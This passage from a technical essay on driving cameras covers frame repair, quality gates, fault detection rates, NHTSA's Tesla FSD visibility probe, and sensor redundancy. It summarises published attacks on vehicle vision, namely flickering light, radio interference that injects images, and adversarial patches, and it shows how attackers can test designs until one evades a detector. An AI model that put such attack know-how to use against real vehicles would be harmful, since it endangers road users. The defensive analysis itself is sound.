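They also shifted the correct clean frame sideways or vertically before copying from it. Recall fell to 0.802 with a shift of 2 pixels, 0.665 with 5 and 0.618 with 10. With a shift of 40 pixels, recall was 0.578, slightly worse than with the marks left in place, although SSIM was still higher than without repair (0.754 against 0.727).

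One likely reason is that the shift breaks the outline of any object that is only partly covered. Another is the scoring, which requires the detected and true boxes to overlap by 50%, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. For a pedestrian 17 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 5 pixels gives an overlap of 12/22, or 55%, but a shift of 6 gives only 48%, so the detector may find the person and still be scored as having missed them.

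Small shifts like these happen quickly on the road. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 40 m ahead and 2 m to the side appears 1,000 × 2/40 = 50 pixels from the centre of the image. Four frames later the car is 2 m closer, and the pedestrian appears at 52.6 pixels. The pedestrian has moved 2.6 pixels in the image in 0.13 seconds, more than the shift that cut recall to 0.802. In the example camera, which has a narrower view and a focal length of about 1,370 pixels, the movement would be 3.6 pixels. Simple copying therefore suits a car that is stationary or moving very slowly.

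A moving car needs motion compensation, which means working out where each part of the scene was in the earlier frame. Hirohashi, Liu and colleagues, in *Removal of Image Obstacles for Vehicle-mounted Surrounding Monitoring Cameras* (2020), did this for rear-view cameras with raindrops or dirt on the lens. Their method has four steps:

1. A detector marks the covered pixels in each frame.
2. A neural network estimates the optical flow, the movement of every pixel between one frame and the next, including those behind the dirt.
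3. For each covered pixel, the software follows the flow backwards, frame by frame, until it reaches a frame in which that point was visible.
4. It copies the pixel from that frame into the current one.

An earlier, simpler version copied everything from the previous repaired frame. Flow rarely moves a pixel by a whole number of positions, so each copy had to blend neighbouring pixels, and repeated copying blurred the picture. Following the flow back to the original pixel avoids this blurring but uses more memory.

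Hirohashi's team tested the methods on 22 parking scenes. The blurrier version had better scores, with a PSNR of 17.8 decibels against 16.7 for the full method. But six people who ranked the images by how natural they looked preferred the full method. A slightly misplaced edge produces larger pixel errors when it is sharp than when it is blurred, so blurring it raises the PSNR. Neither test measured detection, because the system was meant to help a human driver watching a screen.

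This method is harder to use for a front camera. When a car drives straight ahead, the scene mainly expands outwards from the centre of the image, so a point can stay behind the same piece of dirt for a long time. Suppose the mud in the example covers a strip from 50 to 120 pixels right of the centre. The pedestrian, half a metre wide, was last fully visible on the inner side of the mud when the car was 62 m away. That was about 43 frames, or 1.4 seconds, ago, when the pedestrian was 38 pixels tall, compared with 58 now. The software would have to follow the flow back through all 43 frames and enlarge what it found, and the pedestrian could have moved in that time.

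Waiting for the person to emerge on the other side doesn't help much either. They begin to appear when the car is about 26 m away and are fully visible at 20 m, about a metre before the last point where the car can stop in time. If the mud extends to the centre of the image, the person may never have been visible, because distant objects near the car's path first appear close to the centre.

Hirohashi and colleagues state that the method can recover the correct image only if some earlier frame shows the hidden part. If a child walks out from behind a parked van into a part of the view that mud covers, the latest clear image of that spot shows an empty road. The software copies that image, so the repaired frame looks sharp and uses pixels the camera actually recorded, but it doesn't show the child.

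Some mapping software removes pedestrians in this way on purpose. *MagicRoad* (2025) masks vehicles and people in driving footage and fills the gaps by video inpainting to reconstruct the road surface beneath them. It also warns that repairing each frame separately builds up errors across a sequence. A common remedy is to train for consistency between frames. *Joint Flow And Feature Refinement Using Attention For Video Restoration* (2025) moves the previous repaired frame along the optical flow and penalises differences from the current one in areas that hardly change. This reduces flicker, but it does not penalise a repair for leaving the pedestrian out of every frame.

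A network can also learn to combine frames without copying individual pixels. *DriveGuard* (Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2021) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The paper compares versions that receive only the current frame with one that also receives the previous frame. The test images had random noise, lines and blank regions. After the autoencoder rebuilt them, a second network labelled every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

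With the two-frame version, an average of 67.9% of pixels were labelled correctly across all noise levels, compared with 61.5% for the best single-frame version and 52.8% for a median filter. On undamaged images, 74.9% were labelled correctly. Only the two-frame version could restore blank regions, including a missing lane line and a painted arrow. But those regions were at random positions, whereas mud stays in place and usually hides the same spot in both frames. At 30 frames per second, the example car also moves only half a metre between frames, so the second frame adds little new information.

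### Predicting tracked objects through a gap

The car can also use earlier measurements to keep tracking an object the camera can no longer see. Tracking software stores an estimated position and speed for each object. To update them, it first predicts the new state from a motion model, p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, uₖ), where xₖ is the state at step k and uₖ is any known control input. It then corrects the prediction using the new measurement zₖ and a sensor model, p(zₖ | xₖ). *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) describes this process for a robot estimating its own position, and it works the same way for other road users. If mud hides a pedestrian, there is no new measurement, so the software repeats the prediction step and the estimate becomes less certain.

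If the software knows the pedestrian's sideways speed to within 0.5 m/s, this error adds 0.17 m of uncertainty to their predicted position after 10 frames, which is small enough to ignore. After 1.4 seconds it adds 0.7 m, even if the pedestrian keeps moving as before. The pedestrian may also change speed or direction. Someone standing 2 m to the side of the car's centre line has to move only 1.1 m to be in the path of a car 1.8 m wide. At 1.5 m/s that takes about 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 11 m. Prediction therefore works for brief gaps, but during longer ones the planner has to allow for everywhere the person could have gone.

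Trackers normally delete an object after it goes undetected for a set number of frames, so they eventually drop a pedestrian hidden by mud that stays on the lens. Prediction also can't help with someone the camera has never seen, such as a child behind a van, because there is no track to continue.

The software must also determine how the car has moved. It can estimate this from the camera's images by visual odometry, which finds the same distinctive points in consecutive frames and calculates the rotation and direction of travel that best explain how they shifted. Each estimate builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. Berntzen and colleagues consider a simple version accurate enough for distances under 5 m, which the example car covers in a third of a second. A single ordinary camera also can't measure the distance travelled unless something else provides the scale.

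Their own experiment shows how different the problem is at low speed. A simulated indoor robot followed a painted line using one camera that measured colour and depth. When the robot lost the line, it turned on the spot to look for it. If that failed, it drove back to positions it had stored. It recovered in 86.6% of 119 trials, with a median time of 3.26 seconds. A car at 15 m/s covers 49 m in that time and can't turn on the spot.

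In their survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a recovery "shallow" if the vehicle keeps its normal controller and, for example, corrects that controller's input, and "deep" if it switches to a controller designed for recovery. Image repair and prediction are usually shallow. The survey found only 30 relevant papers published between 2014 and 2023, far fewer than on detecting attacks.

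### Restoring every image before detection

Haze, rain, noise and poor light usually leave more of the scene in the image than solid mud does. Many systems therefore restore every bad-weather image before passing it to the detector, and several recent studies report that this improves detection. *USRNet* (2025) reports gains on both artificially and naturally degraded images. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) restored synthetically damaged aerial images for a detector trained only on clean ones, and recovered 75.7% of the mAP@0.5 that the detector had lost.

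Restoration can improve detection much less on real images than on synthetic ones. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), one restoration network raised a detector's mAP from 50.5 to 77.9 on synthetic haze, but only from 42.6 to 45.5 on real haze. A network trained on synthetic haze may partly learn to undo the formula that produced it. The paper's own method, which links restoration and detection more closely, still scored much higher on synthetic haze (82.5) than on real haze (49.2).

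An alternative to restoration is to train the detector on degraded images. According to *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025), restoring first and detecting afterwards generally performs worse, largely because restoration can alter the image's original features. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which images that looked better after restoration did not necessarily give the best detection.

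This makes sense, because restoration adds no information about the scene. What it can do is make the image look more like those the detector learned from. That helps a detector trained only on clear weather, and should help less if the detector has already learned to handle rain and fog. (Some detectors that combine several sensors repair their internal features instead of the picture, with help from the other sensor.)

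Restoration can also do harm by changing the details that matter. *Restore What Matters* (2026) describes this in software that identifies people, where a restored image may be clearer but no longer show the features of the right person. It argues for training restoration and recognition together, since nothing otherwise forces the restoration network to preserve those features. A similar problem could arise in driving if a repair smooths away the outline of a pedestrian's legs, even though the car doesn't need to know who the pedestrian is.

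### Deciding whether to use a repair

The car could check each repair and discard any that do harm. Choudhry and Das call their check a quality gate. It accepts a repaired frame only if the detector's recall is no lower than on the unrepaired frame, the number of false reports hasn't risen, and SSIM is at least 0.5. If a repair fails the check, the system warns that the frame is unreliable. For scoring, however, Choudhry and Das use the detections from the unrepaired frame.

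The full system uses the median filter for specks and Stable Diffusion for solid patterns. Its recall is 0.304 without the gate and 0.608 with it, slightly above the 0.588 for no repair. The gate accepts only 25.8% of the repairs.

But every part of this check uses the clean frame, which a car on the road doesn't have. Recall and false reports are measured against the objects found in the clean frame, and SSIM compares the repair with that frame directly. With the clean frame available, the gate can always reject a repair that lowers recall, so the guarantee that the output is never worse than the unrepaired frame follows from the rule itself. Choudhry and Das suggest that consistency over time, detector confidence, the plausibility of detected objects or disagreement with other sensors could replace the clean frame, but they leave this to future work. Their timing of 3.6 ms covers only the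 structural check and excludes the extra detector runs, which take 145 ms each.

Even with access to the answer, the gated system had lower recall than LaMa used on every frame, which reached 0.667. Gating LaMa lowered its recall only slightly, to 0.664, and raised its precision from 0.892 to 0.941.

The gated results also give an estimate of how much Stable Diffusion lowered recall. After gating, its recall was 0.725 on the 400 frames with solid patterns and 0.608 over all 500 frames, so the 100 frames with specks must have averaged about 0.14. The gate never lowers recall, so the frames with specks can't have averaged more than about 0.14 before repair, and those with solid patterns must have averaged at least 0.70. Stable Diffusion reduced that to 0.339, roughly halving recall on the patterns the system had chosen it for.

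*TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) decides whether to use a repaired image without needing a clean frame. It runs the detector on the repaired image and treats the objects found there as provisional labels. It then calculates how changing each pixel of the damaged image would affect the detection of those objects, and compares this with the changes the repair made, over an 8 × 8 grid of regions. A simple statistical model uses these results and other measurements, 43 numbers in all, to predict whether the repair will help. If the predicted benefit is too small, the system keeps the damaged image.

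Pham tested repair on 200 everyday photographs with noise, blur, artificial rain or poor focus, each at three strengths. Repair improved detection on average, but in 18.1% of the 2,400 cases it lowered F1 or caused the detector to miss more objects. In one photograph, the detector correctly identified a cow before repair but called it a horse afterwards, with higher confidence. In an earlier set of 500 noisy photographs, the changes were harmful in 48.3% of the image regions that repair altered, and every image contained both helpful and harmful changes.

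The model learned only from images with random noise. On the other three kinds of damage, it reduced the share of harmful repairs from 18.3% to 11.6% and kept 98.8% of the average precision that came from repairing everything. On 198 photographs of real rain, repairing every image raised average precision from 0.358 to 0.382. TaskGuard accepted only eight of the repairs and reached 0.377, so most of the benefit came from those eight.

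This is much better evidence for a usable gate than REVIVE provides, but it concerns blur and rain rather than solid mud. Pham also notes a weakness that would matter for inpainting. If the repair makes the detector confidently report a false object, that object becomes one of the provisional labels and can cause the gate to make the wrong decision. The method is also slow because it has to produce the repair before checking it. Restoration, checking and detection took about 803 ms per image on a workstation graphics card. The example car would travel 12 m in that time, more than half of the 21 m it has before it must brake.

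## Noticing that a reading is false

Masks, repairs and cautious driving all depend on the car first detecting that something is wrong. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Abrar and Hariri, 2023) describes the usual form of this check. Software compares each new sample with a stored model of normal behaviour, gives it an abnormality score, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A missed detection is a corrupted reading that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a sound reading that scores above it. Delay is the time from the start of the corruption to the alarm.

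### Misses, false alarms and delay

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound frames and on 2 for corrupted ones. The two curves overlap, so moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. At 30 frames a second, the camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Corrupted frames missed |
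|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 17,100 | 16% |
| 1.88 | 3% | 3,240 | 45% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 108 | 86% |

A check that wrongly flags 3% of clean frames would raise about 3,240 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second, and a car can't brake that often. Choudhry and Das's classifier for blocked lenses is 97% accurate, so it would have this false alarm rate if it erred as often on clean frames as it does overall. If one frame in a thousand is corrupted and the check catches 90% of those, the same hour would bring only about 97 true alarms.

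A simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait for five alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of five consecutive false alarms would be 0.03⁵, or about 1 in 41 million, which comes to 0.003 false alarms an hour. Five frames last a sixth of a second, during which the example car travels 2.5 m. That seems small compared with the 21 m it has before it must brake.

But the 2.5 m figure assumes that the check catches every corrupted frame. The check in the middle row catches only 55% of them, and a single miss restarts the count, so getting five in a row would take about 42 frames on average, which is the car's entire margin. A looser rule, which raises an alarm when the check flags any five of the last ten frames, works better. It gives a 74% chance of an alarm within 5 m of travel, with at most 0.6 false alarms an hour.

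These figures for combined frames all assume that the frames are independent, but consecutive frames are far from independent. The car moves only half a metre between them, so if low sun on a wet road triggers a false alarm in one frame, the same conditions are present in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, with the overall rate still at 3%. The 3,240 alarms an hour would then arrive in about 324 runs, 213 of which would last five frames or longer. If the alarms instead came in unbroken ten-second stretches, there would be about 11 stretches an hour, and the five-frame rule would stop none of them. Both rates are thousands of times higher than the 0.003 an hour calculated by assuming independence.

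Misses persist in the same way. To learn how a check behaves over time, testers have to run it on long continuous drives and count separate episodes. Tests on shuffled single frames, the source of most image classifiers' accuracy figures, can't measure this.

### What one camera can check about itself

The checks that need the least computation use simple image statistics. Software can raise an alarm if the picture is too bright or too dark, if it changes too much from one frame to the next, or if the automatic exposure suddenly shortens. It can also check for areas with little fine detail, since mud on the lens is far out of focus. A clear sky and a smooth wall also have little detail, so this last check requires a rough estimate of where detail should appear.

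Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, showed that such checks may detect little. They pointed a flickering light at rolling-shutter cameras, which brightened only some bands of the picture. They produced these bands on seven cameras, then added them to footage from a driving and a surveillance dataset to measure the effect on object detectors. At the most damaging settings, a detector missed up to 75% of the objects it had found without the bands.

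A steady bright light is much easier to notice than the bands, since it changes the whole picture at once and forces the exposure down. It may also do less harm. Köhler and his co-authors point out that it wipes out one area completely but often only tints the rest, and detectors rely more on edges than on tint. The bands add false edges across the image, yet they barely changed the common measures of image distortion that the team tried.

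A band 20 rows high that is 100 grey levels too bright raises the average brightness of a 960-row picture by about 2 levels, which is less than the change from driving under a tree. A check on average brightness could therefore miss the band, even though 20 rows are a third of the height of the pedestrian at 40 m.

The attacker in this study couldn't see the camera's output, so the bands fell at random heights. A car might therefore miss a given pedestrian in only some frames, and the 75% figure doesn't show how long any one object stayed hidden. The result also dates from 2021 and was measured against the detectors of that time.

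Later work has improved the checks for some of these attacks but not all. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) relies on pixels shielded from light, which can reveal radio interference but not a flickering light. Domeke and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light that didn't trigger the driver-assistance device's "blocked" warning.

**Learned classifiers.** Engineers can train a network to tell intact images from corrupted ones instead of choosing a statistic by hand. Köhler and colleagues proposed attaching a small classifier to the object detector's backbone, the layers that extract features from the image. This adds little computation because the detector needs those features anyway. Unlike average brightness, the features also capture the fine detail that the bands disturb.

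How well this sort of classifier works depends on its training examples. If it has learned from mud, raindrops and glare, it may miss a scratch that produces a streak only at night, and its designers won't find out until they test it on such a scratch. It also needs examples of uncorrupted images that look corrupted, such as those of tunnels and empty snowfields, or it will raise false alarms in those places.

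**Consistency over time.** Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while most of the scene moves, so software can look for areas that don't change as the car drives. In four frames, a pedestrian 40 m away shifts by less than 4 pixels, and the distant road ahead by even less, so a dependable comparison takes tens of frames. The check can also mistake a clean part of the image for dirt. A van ahead travelling at the same speed can fill the same pixels for minutes, and a five-frame rule doesn't stop the false alarm because it fires in every frame.

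Flicker bands are easier to recognise by their movement. They drift steadily down the picture or stay at one height, depending on the timing of the light, whereas real objects grow and move outwards as the car drives past them.

**Agreement with the car's own motion.** Wheel sensors measure the car's speed and inertial sensors measure its rate of turn, so the car's software can predict how the camera image should change. The pedestrian, 58 pixels tall at 40 m, should be 66 pixels tall ten frames later, at 35 m. A false figure that stays at 58 pixels fails this check. After five frames the difference is only 4 pixels, which could easily be jitter in the detector's bounding box, so the check needs about ten frames, or a third of a second.

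It can also miss a false reading because the software doesn't know how the other object is moving. For example, the scratched lens can make a parked car at 40 m appear 36% too far away, at 54 m. As the example car approaches at 15 m/s, the apparent distance shrinks at 20.4 m/s, as the software would expect if the other car were rolling towards it at 5.4 m/s.

Abrar and Hariri applied the idea to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Their model predicts a car's sideways speed and rate of turn from its current state and steering angle. They drove a 39 cm model car, blinded its depth camera with a laser so that it would brake poorly at obstacles, and recorded about 45,000 samples of normal driving and 44,000 under attack. Each sample included the speeds, steering, throttle and distance to the obstacle. They trained seven standard classifiers on this data.

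I doubt this would carry over to the example. Their car's nominal speed was 1 m/s, and the check relies partly on how a false reading affects the driving. If mud hides the pedestrian, the car keeps going straight at a steady speed, as it would on an empty road. By the time its behaviour looks abnormal, it may be too late to brake.

### Tesla's camera checks on the road

The best record of such checks in ordinary traffic comes from an investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to sense the road and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla used both cameras and radar until mid-2021. When it began to drop radar, it introduced what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

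The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the new stage, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA lists glare and airborne obscurants among the conditions, so these cases are faults, and nobody has suggested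 an attack.

The agency complains about delay as much as about misses. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to a warning. At 15 m/s the car covers 22.5 m in that time and then needs 19 m to stop, so the warning must come at least 41 m before the obstacle. In the example, a warning when the pedestrian is 40 m away would be slightly too late. A car that brakes by itself doesn't travel those 22.5 m waiting for the driver to react.

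Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, and would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA says it is also concerned about the updated version, and it plans to examine six more recent incidents. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a low count. These figures don't give a miss rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the system handled glare or fog correctly.

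NHTSA's summary of the earlier stage cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. Software that reads the sensor more directly can recover detail in bright areas if the image processor clipped it, but not if the sensor's own pixels were saturated.

NHTSA asked for a technical description of this capability in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026 with 24 numbered requests. Several other requests concern the trade-offs above. NHTSA wants the thresholds of two visibility classifiers, their counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of their training images that show fog, glare or dust. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue the alert and to disengage. It also asks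 what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased misses.

Tesla had already made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable in 2024, when it changed the colour from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why. Drivers may have been getting too many false alarms, but this is a guess. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook a real one. The agency also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

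NHTSA had also looked into false alarms. On the day of the letter, it closed a 2022 investigation into 695,000 Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Those cars may have braked for reasons unrelated to poor visibility, but the two decisions suggest that a regulator will tolerate needless slowing much more readily than a crash without warning.

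Tesla's general defence is that the driver is responsible. It has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to a news story about a separate FSD investigation, reposted by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group. This is a fair point about legal responsibility, but drivers can only intervene if they know they need to. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest the drivers may not have known that the situation was beyond FSD's abilities. In its letter, NHTSA also quotes statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, that give the opposite impression to Tesla's warnings, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate.

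Much of the evidence may stay private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated 9 March, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its data on eight incidents. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes, the alerts, false braking and "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after mid-October 2026, describes the investigation as still open and lists no recall from it.

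### False content in a picture that looks sound

Glare and fog make an image look bad, but replaced content can look normal. Köhler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cameras detected objects projected onto the road as real ones, and others in which the experimenters projected false objects onto the lens. In both cases, the camera correctly recorded the light that reached it.

False content can also enter the image behind the lens. In *GhostShot* (2025), Ren, Jiang and colleagues used radio interference to add grey or coloured pictures of their choice to the output of 15 commercial cameras under normal lighting. The added pictures made vision software report road objects, forest fires and signs of cancer that weren't there, and could also fool people. The rest of the image stayed the same, so a simple check for sudden changes across the whole image wouldn't catch them.

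This gives an attacker far more control than the flickering light did in 2021, but it was shown on a different type of sensor. All 15 cameras had CCD sensors, which are common in medicine, industry and astronomy. Most car cameras use the cheaper CMOS type, so the result does not show that today's cars are vulnerable. The interference also had to be weak enough not to overexpose the picture or disrupt the camera's communication, since either would be easy to notice.

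The shielded-pixel check would catch a picture of this kind if the interference reached those pixels, but Ren's team could choose which parts of the image to alter. A still picture of a pedestrian would fail the motion check within about ten frames because it wouldn't grow. But the team also showed that it could inject moving video, and a video whose figure grew at the right rate would pass. To make one, an attacker would need to know the car's speed and keep up with its changes, which should be much harder than adding a picture to a fixed security camera.

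None of these checks is much use against a printed adversarial patch. The patch is a real object, so its image grows as the car approaches, moves outwards at the correct rate, and looks the same from one frame to the next. A check for patches must therefore examine the content of the scene for anything that could be there to mislead the detector.

### Finding and removing a patch

Patch removal has three steps. First, software finds the patch, either with a network trained to outline such patterns or by searching for areas with unusually dense, irregular texture. Next, it masks that area by setting the pixels to grey or black. Then it may fill the hole by inpainting before it runs the detector again. Masking matters most because it turns false content into a known gap.

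How much masking a patch helps depends on what the patch covers. If someone sticks a small patch beside a traffic light to confuse the detector, masking it can let the detector find the light again. If the patch is on a pedestrian's jacket, the head and legs are still visible, which may be enough to detect the person. But if a poster covers a road sign, none of the sign is visible, and inpainting can only fill the gap from its prior.

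The first step can also make both kinds of error. If it misses part of the patch, the remainder may still mislead the detector. If it mistakes a patterned coat, a shop sign or a mural for a patch, it masks something real. At 40 m, the pedestrian in the patterned coat covers 58 × 17 pixels, so a single false alarm by the patch finder could erase the whole person and cause the failure that the removal step is meant to prevent.

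Suppose a patch finder catches 95% of patches made by attackers who want to mislead the detector and don't know the finder exists. An attacker who does know can test designs in private and keep one that works. If each new design has an independent 5% chance of getting past the finder, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 designs will, and the attacker can print that one as often as they like. Defences against patches therefore need two scores, one against attackers who don't know about the defence and one against attackers who do. The second score matters more for a system that anyone can buy and study.

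One family of defences does not need to locate the patch. Software makes many copies of the image, each with a large mask in a different place, and runs the detector on all of them. If the masks are big enough and close enough together, at least one must cover the entire patch, wherever it is, so that copy contains nothing from the attacker. This is guaranteed even if the attacker knows every detail of the method, provided there is only one patch and it is no bigger than the designers assumed.

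This takes a lot of computation for a driving camera. Allowing for one patch of up to 100 × 100 pixels in a 1,280 × 960 frame takes 12 × 9 = 108 masked copies, if the masks are 199 pixels square and spaced at intervals of 100 pixels. At 145 ms per detector run on Choudhry and Das's computer, one frame would take almost 16 seconds. Car hardware would be faster, but it would still have to run the detector 108 times per frame.

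The car then needs a rule for when the copies disagree. They will disagree even on ordinary frames, because a mask 199 pixels wide also hides any real pedestrian behind it. The cautious rule is to accept every object that appears in any copy. This recovers a pedestrian hidden by a patch elsewhere in the picture, but it can miss one who is wearing the patch, because the mask that covers the patch may cover them too. It also accepts the detector's false reports from all 108 copies, so the car brakes needlessly more often.

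### What a second sensor adds

A scratched camera lens or a printed pattern doesn't affect a radar. With a second sensor, the car can compare two estimates of the same quantity and treat their difference, called the residual, as a sign of error. Some systems also use the residual to trigger a repair. The comparison catches errors that are consistent within one camera. For example, the camera with the scratched lens put the parked car at 54 m, and nothing in its own data contradicted that, but a radar reading of 40 m leaves a residual of 14 m.

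The check still needs a threshold. If the camera's distance estimates normally have a standard deviation of 4 m at this range, and the radar's is much smaller, a threshold of 12 m, or three standard deviations, will catch the error caused by the scratch. It will also raise a false alarm in about 0.27% of frames from an undamaged camera, or about 290 an hour, counting consecutive false alarms separately. An error of 8 m would usually go undetected.

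A residual also can't show by itself which sensor is wrong, because it is equally large whether the camera reads 14 m too far or the radar reads 14 m too near. Both sensors may even be right about different things. For example, if a bus has a photograph of a person on its side, a camera may report a person while a lidar reports a flat surface.

When two sensors disagree, the one that fails less often can still be the one more likely to be wrong. Suppose a pedestrian stands at a given spot in 1 frame out of 500. Dirt blocks the camera's view of that spot in 1 frame out of 100, and the radar falsely reports an object there in 1 frame out of 1,000. If the radar reports a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, either dirt is hiding a real pedestrian or the radar is wrong. The first happens in 1/500 × 1/100 of frames, or 1 in 50,000, and the second in about 1 in 1,000. So the camera is right in about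 98% of these disagreements, even though the radar fails less often.

If the camera's self-check reports dirt over the spot where the pedestrian would appear, and such reports are correct 90% of the time, the probability that the pedestrian is real rises from 2% to about 64%. Comparing the sensors shows that something is wrong, and the self-check suggests which sensor is at fault, so it is worth checking the camera even in a car with many other sensors. These percentages hold only if faults affect the sensors independently, which may not be true under attack, because an attacker who can produce a false radar report can do so whenever the camera is dirty.

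The car doesn't always have to identify the false reading before it acts. Even a 2% chance of a pedestrian is reason enough to slow down. But this works only when one of the two possible actions is clearly safer, and a car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree will also brake for false alarms. To keep driving normally, it has to identify which reading to discard. Two sensors are generally not enough for that, but a third can outvote one that is wrong.

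## How many sensors a correction needs

The number of sensors a car needs depends on how many of them may be bad at the same moment. Call the largest such number s. In the worst case, a bad sensor can report anything, including a false value that an attacker has chosen. For sensors that all measure the same quantity without noise, the rule is:

- To detect that something is wrong, the car needs s + 1 sensors.
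- To work out the right value without knowing which sensors are bad, it needs 2s + 1.
- To work out the right value when it already knows which sensors are bad, it needs s + 1.

### Why fewer sensors are not enough

If two different scenes can produce the same image, no method that repairs that image alone can determine which scene the camera saw. The same argument, with two distances instead of two scenes, proves these sensor counts.

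If up to s sensors can be wrong, detecting an error takes s + 1 sensors. Suppose the car has only s sensors and they all read 42 m. The object may be 42 m away, or it may be 25 m away with every sensor wrong by the same amount. No check can tell these cases apart. With one more sensor, at least one must be sound, so any distance they all agree on is the true one.

Suppose the car has 2s sensors, of which up to s may be corrupted. If half read 42 m and the other half read 25 m, either half could be wrong. One more sensor breaks the tie, because at least s + 1 sensors then read the true distance and at most s can read a false one.

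**Correcting with known bad sensors.** If the car has s sensors and knows that all of them are bad, it has no usable reading and can't tell whether the object is at 25 m or 42 m. If it has s + 1 sensors and no more than s are bad, it has at least one good reading and knows which one to use.

| Bad sensors (s) | Sensors needed to detect | To correct | To correct if the car knows which are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
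| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

According to the table, three sensors can detect two bad ones or correct one, but not both at once. If two sensors read 42 m and one reads 25 m, a majority vote gives 42 m. That is right if one sensor is bad, but if two are, it may be wrong and the car would get no warning. With a fourth sensor, the car could accept only distances on which at least three sensors agree. It could then correct one bad sensor, and two bad sensors could never make it accept a false distance.

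A sensor that the car has identified as bad is an erasure, and the car can ignore it. If it ignores k such sensors and up to s others may have undetected faults, it needs k + 2s + 1 sensors in total. Each undetected fault therefore requires two extra sensors, compared with one for a detected fault. This is a strong argument for the camera's self-checks, since a car that reliably detects mud on its lens can manage with two sensors instead of three. But if a false alarm makes a car with three sensors discard a working camera, the remaining two can detect a bad reading but can't correct it.

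### A camera, a radar and a lidar

Suppose the camera measures the distance to a stationary car as 42 m and the radar measures it as 25 m. These two readings alone aren't enough to determine which sensor is right. The example car needs 19 m to stop from 15 m/s, so it can travel another 23 m (1.5 seconds) before it must brake if the camera is right, but only 6 m (0.4 seconds) if the radar is right.

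A lidar then reads 25.4 m. If at most one sensor is bad, it must be the camera, because if the camera were right, both the radar and the lidar would be wrong. The 0.4 m difference between the radar and the lidar is ordinary noise.

The car can take the median of the three readings, here 25.4 m, without identifying the bad sensor. With at most one bad sensor, the median always lies between two sound readings or equals one of them. A camera reading of 5 m would give a median of 25 m, and a reading of 500 m would give 25.4 m. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation*, mention this method as an option when each sensor can supply the full estimate by itself.

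Without the lidar, the car has two possible distances. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes the same outcome in more general systems. When there is too little redundancy, the true state may be among the candidates, but there is no way to tell which one it is. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) points out that majority voting also stops working.

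The car can still plan for an obstacle at 25 m, which is safe in both cases. So s + 1 sensors may be enough for a safe decision even though they are not enough for a correct estimate. Even a reliable list of possible distances takes some redundancy, because if the only sensor may be bad, every distance is possible. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) notes that the system must be able to form estimates without some of its sensors.

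### Distances and speeds that change

A moving object has both a distance d and a closing speed v, which together make up its state. If the speed is constant and the sensors take a reading every 0.1 seconds, the state changes as follows:

d(t + 1) = d(t) − 0.1 v(t), v(t + 1) = v(t)

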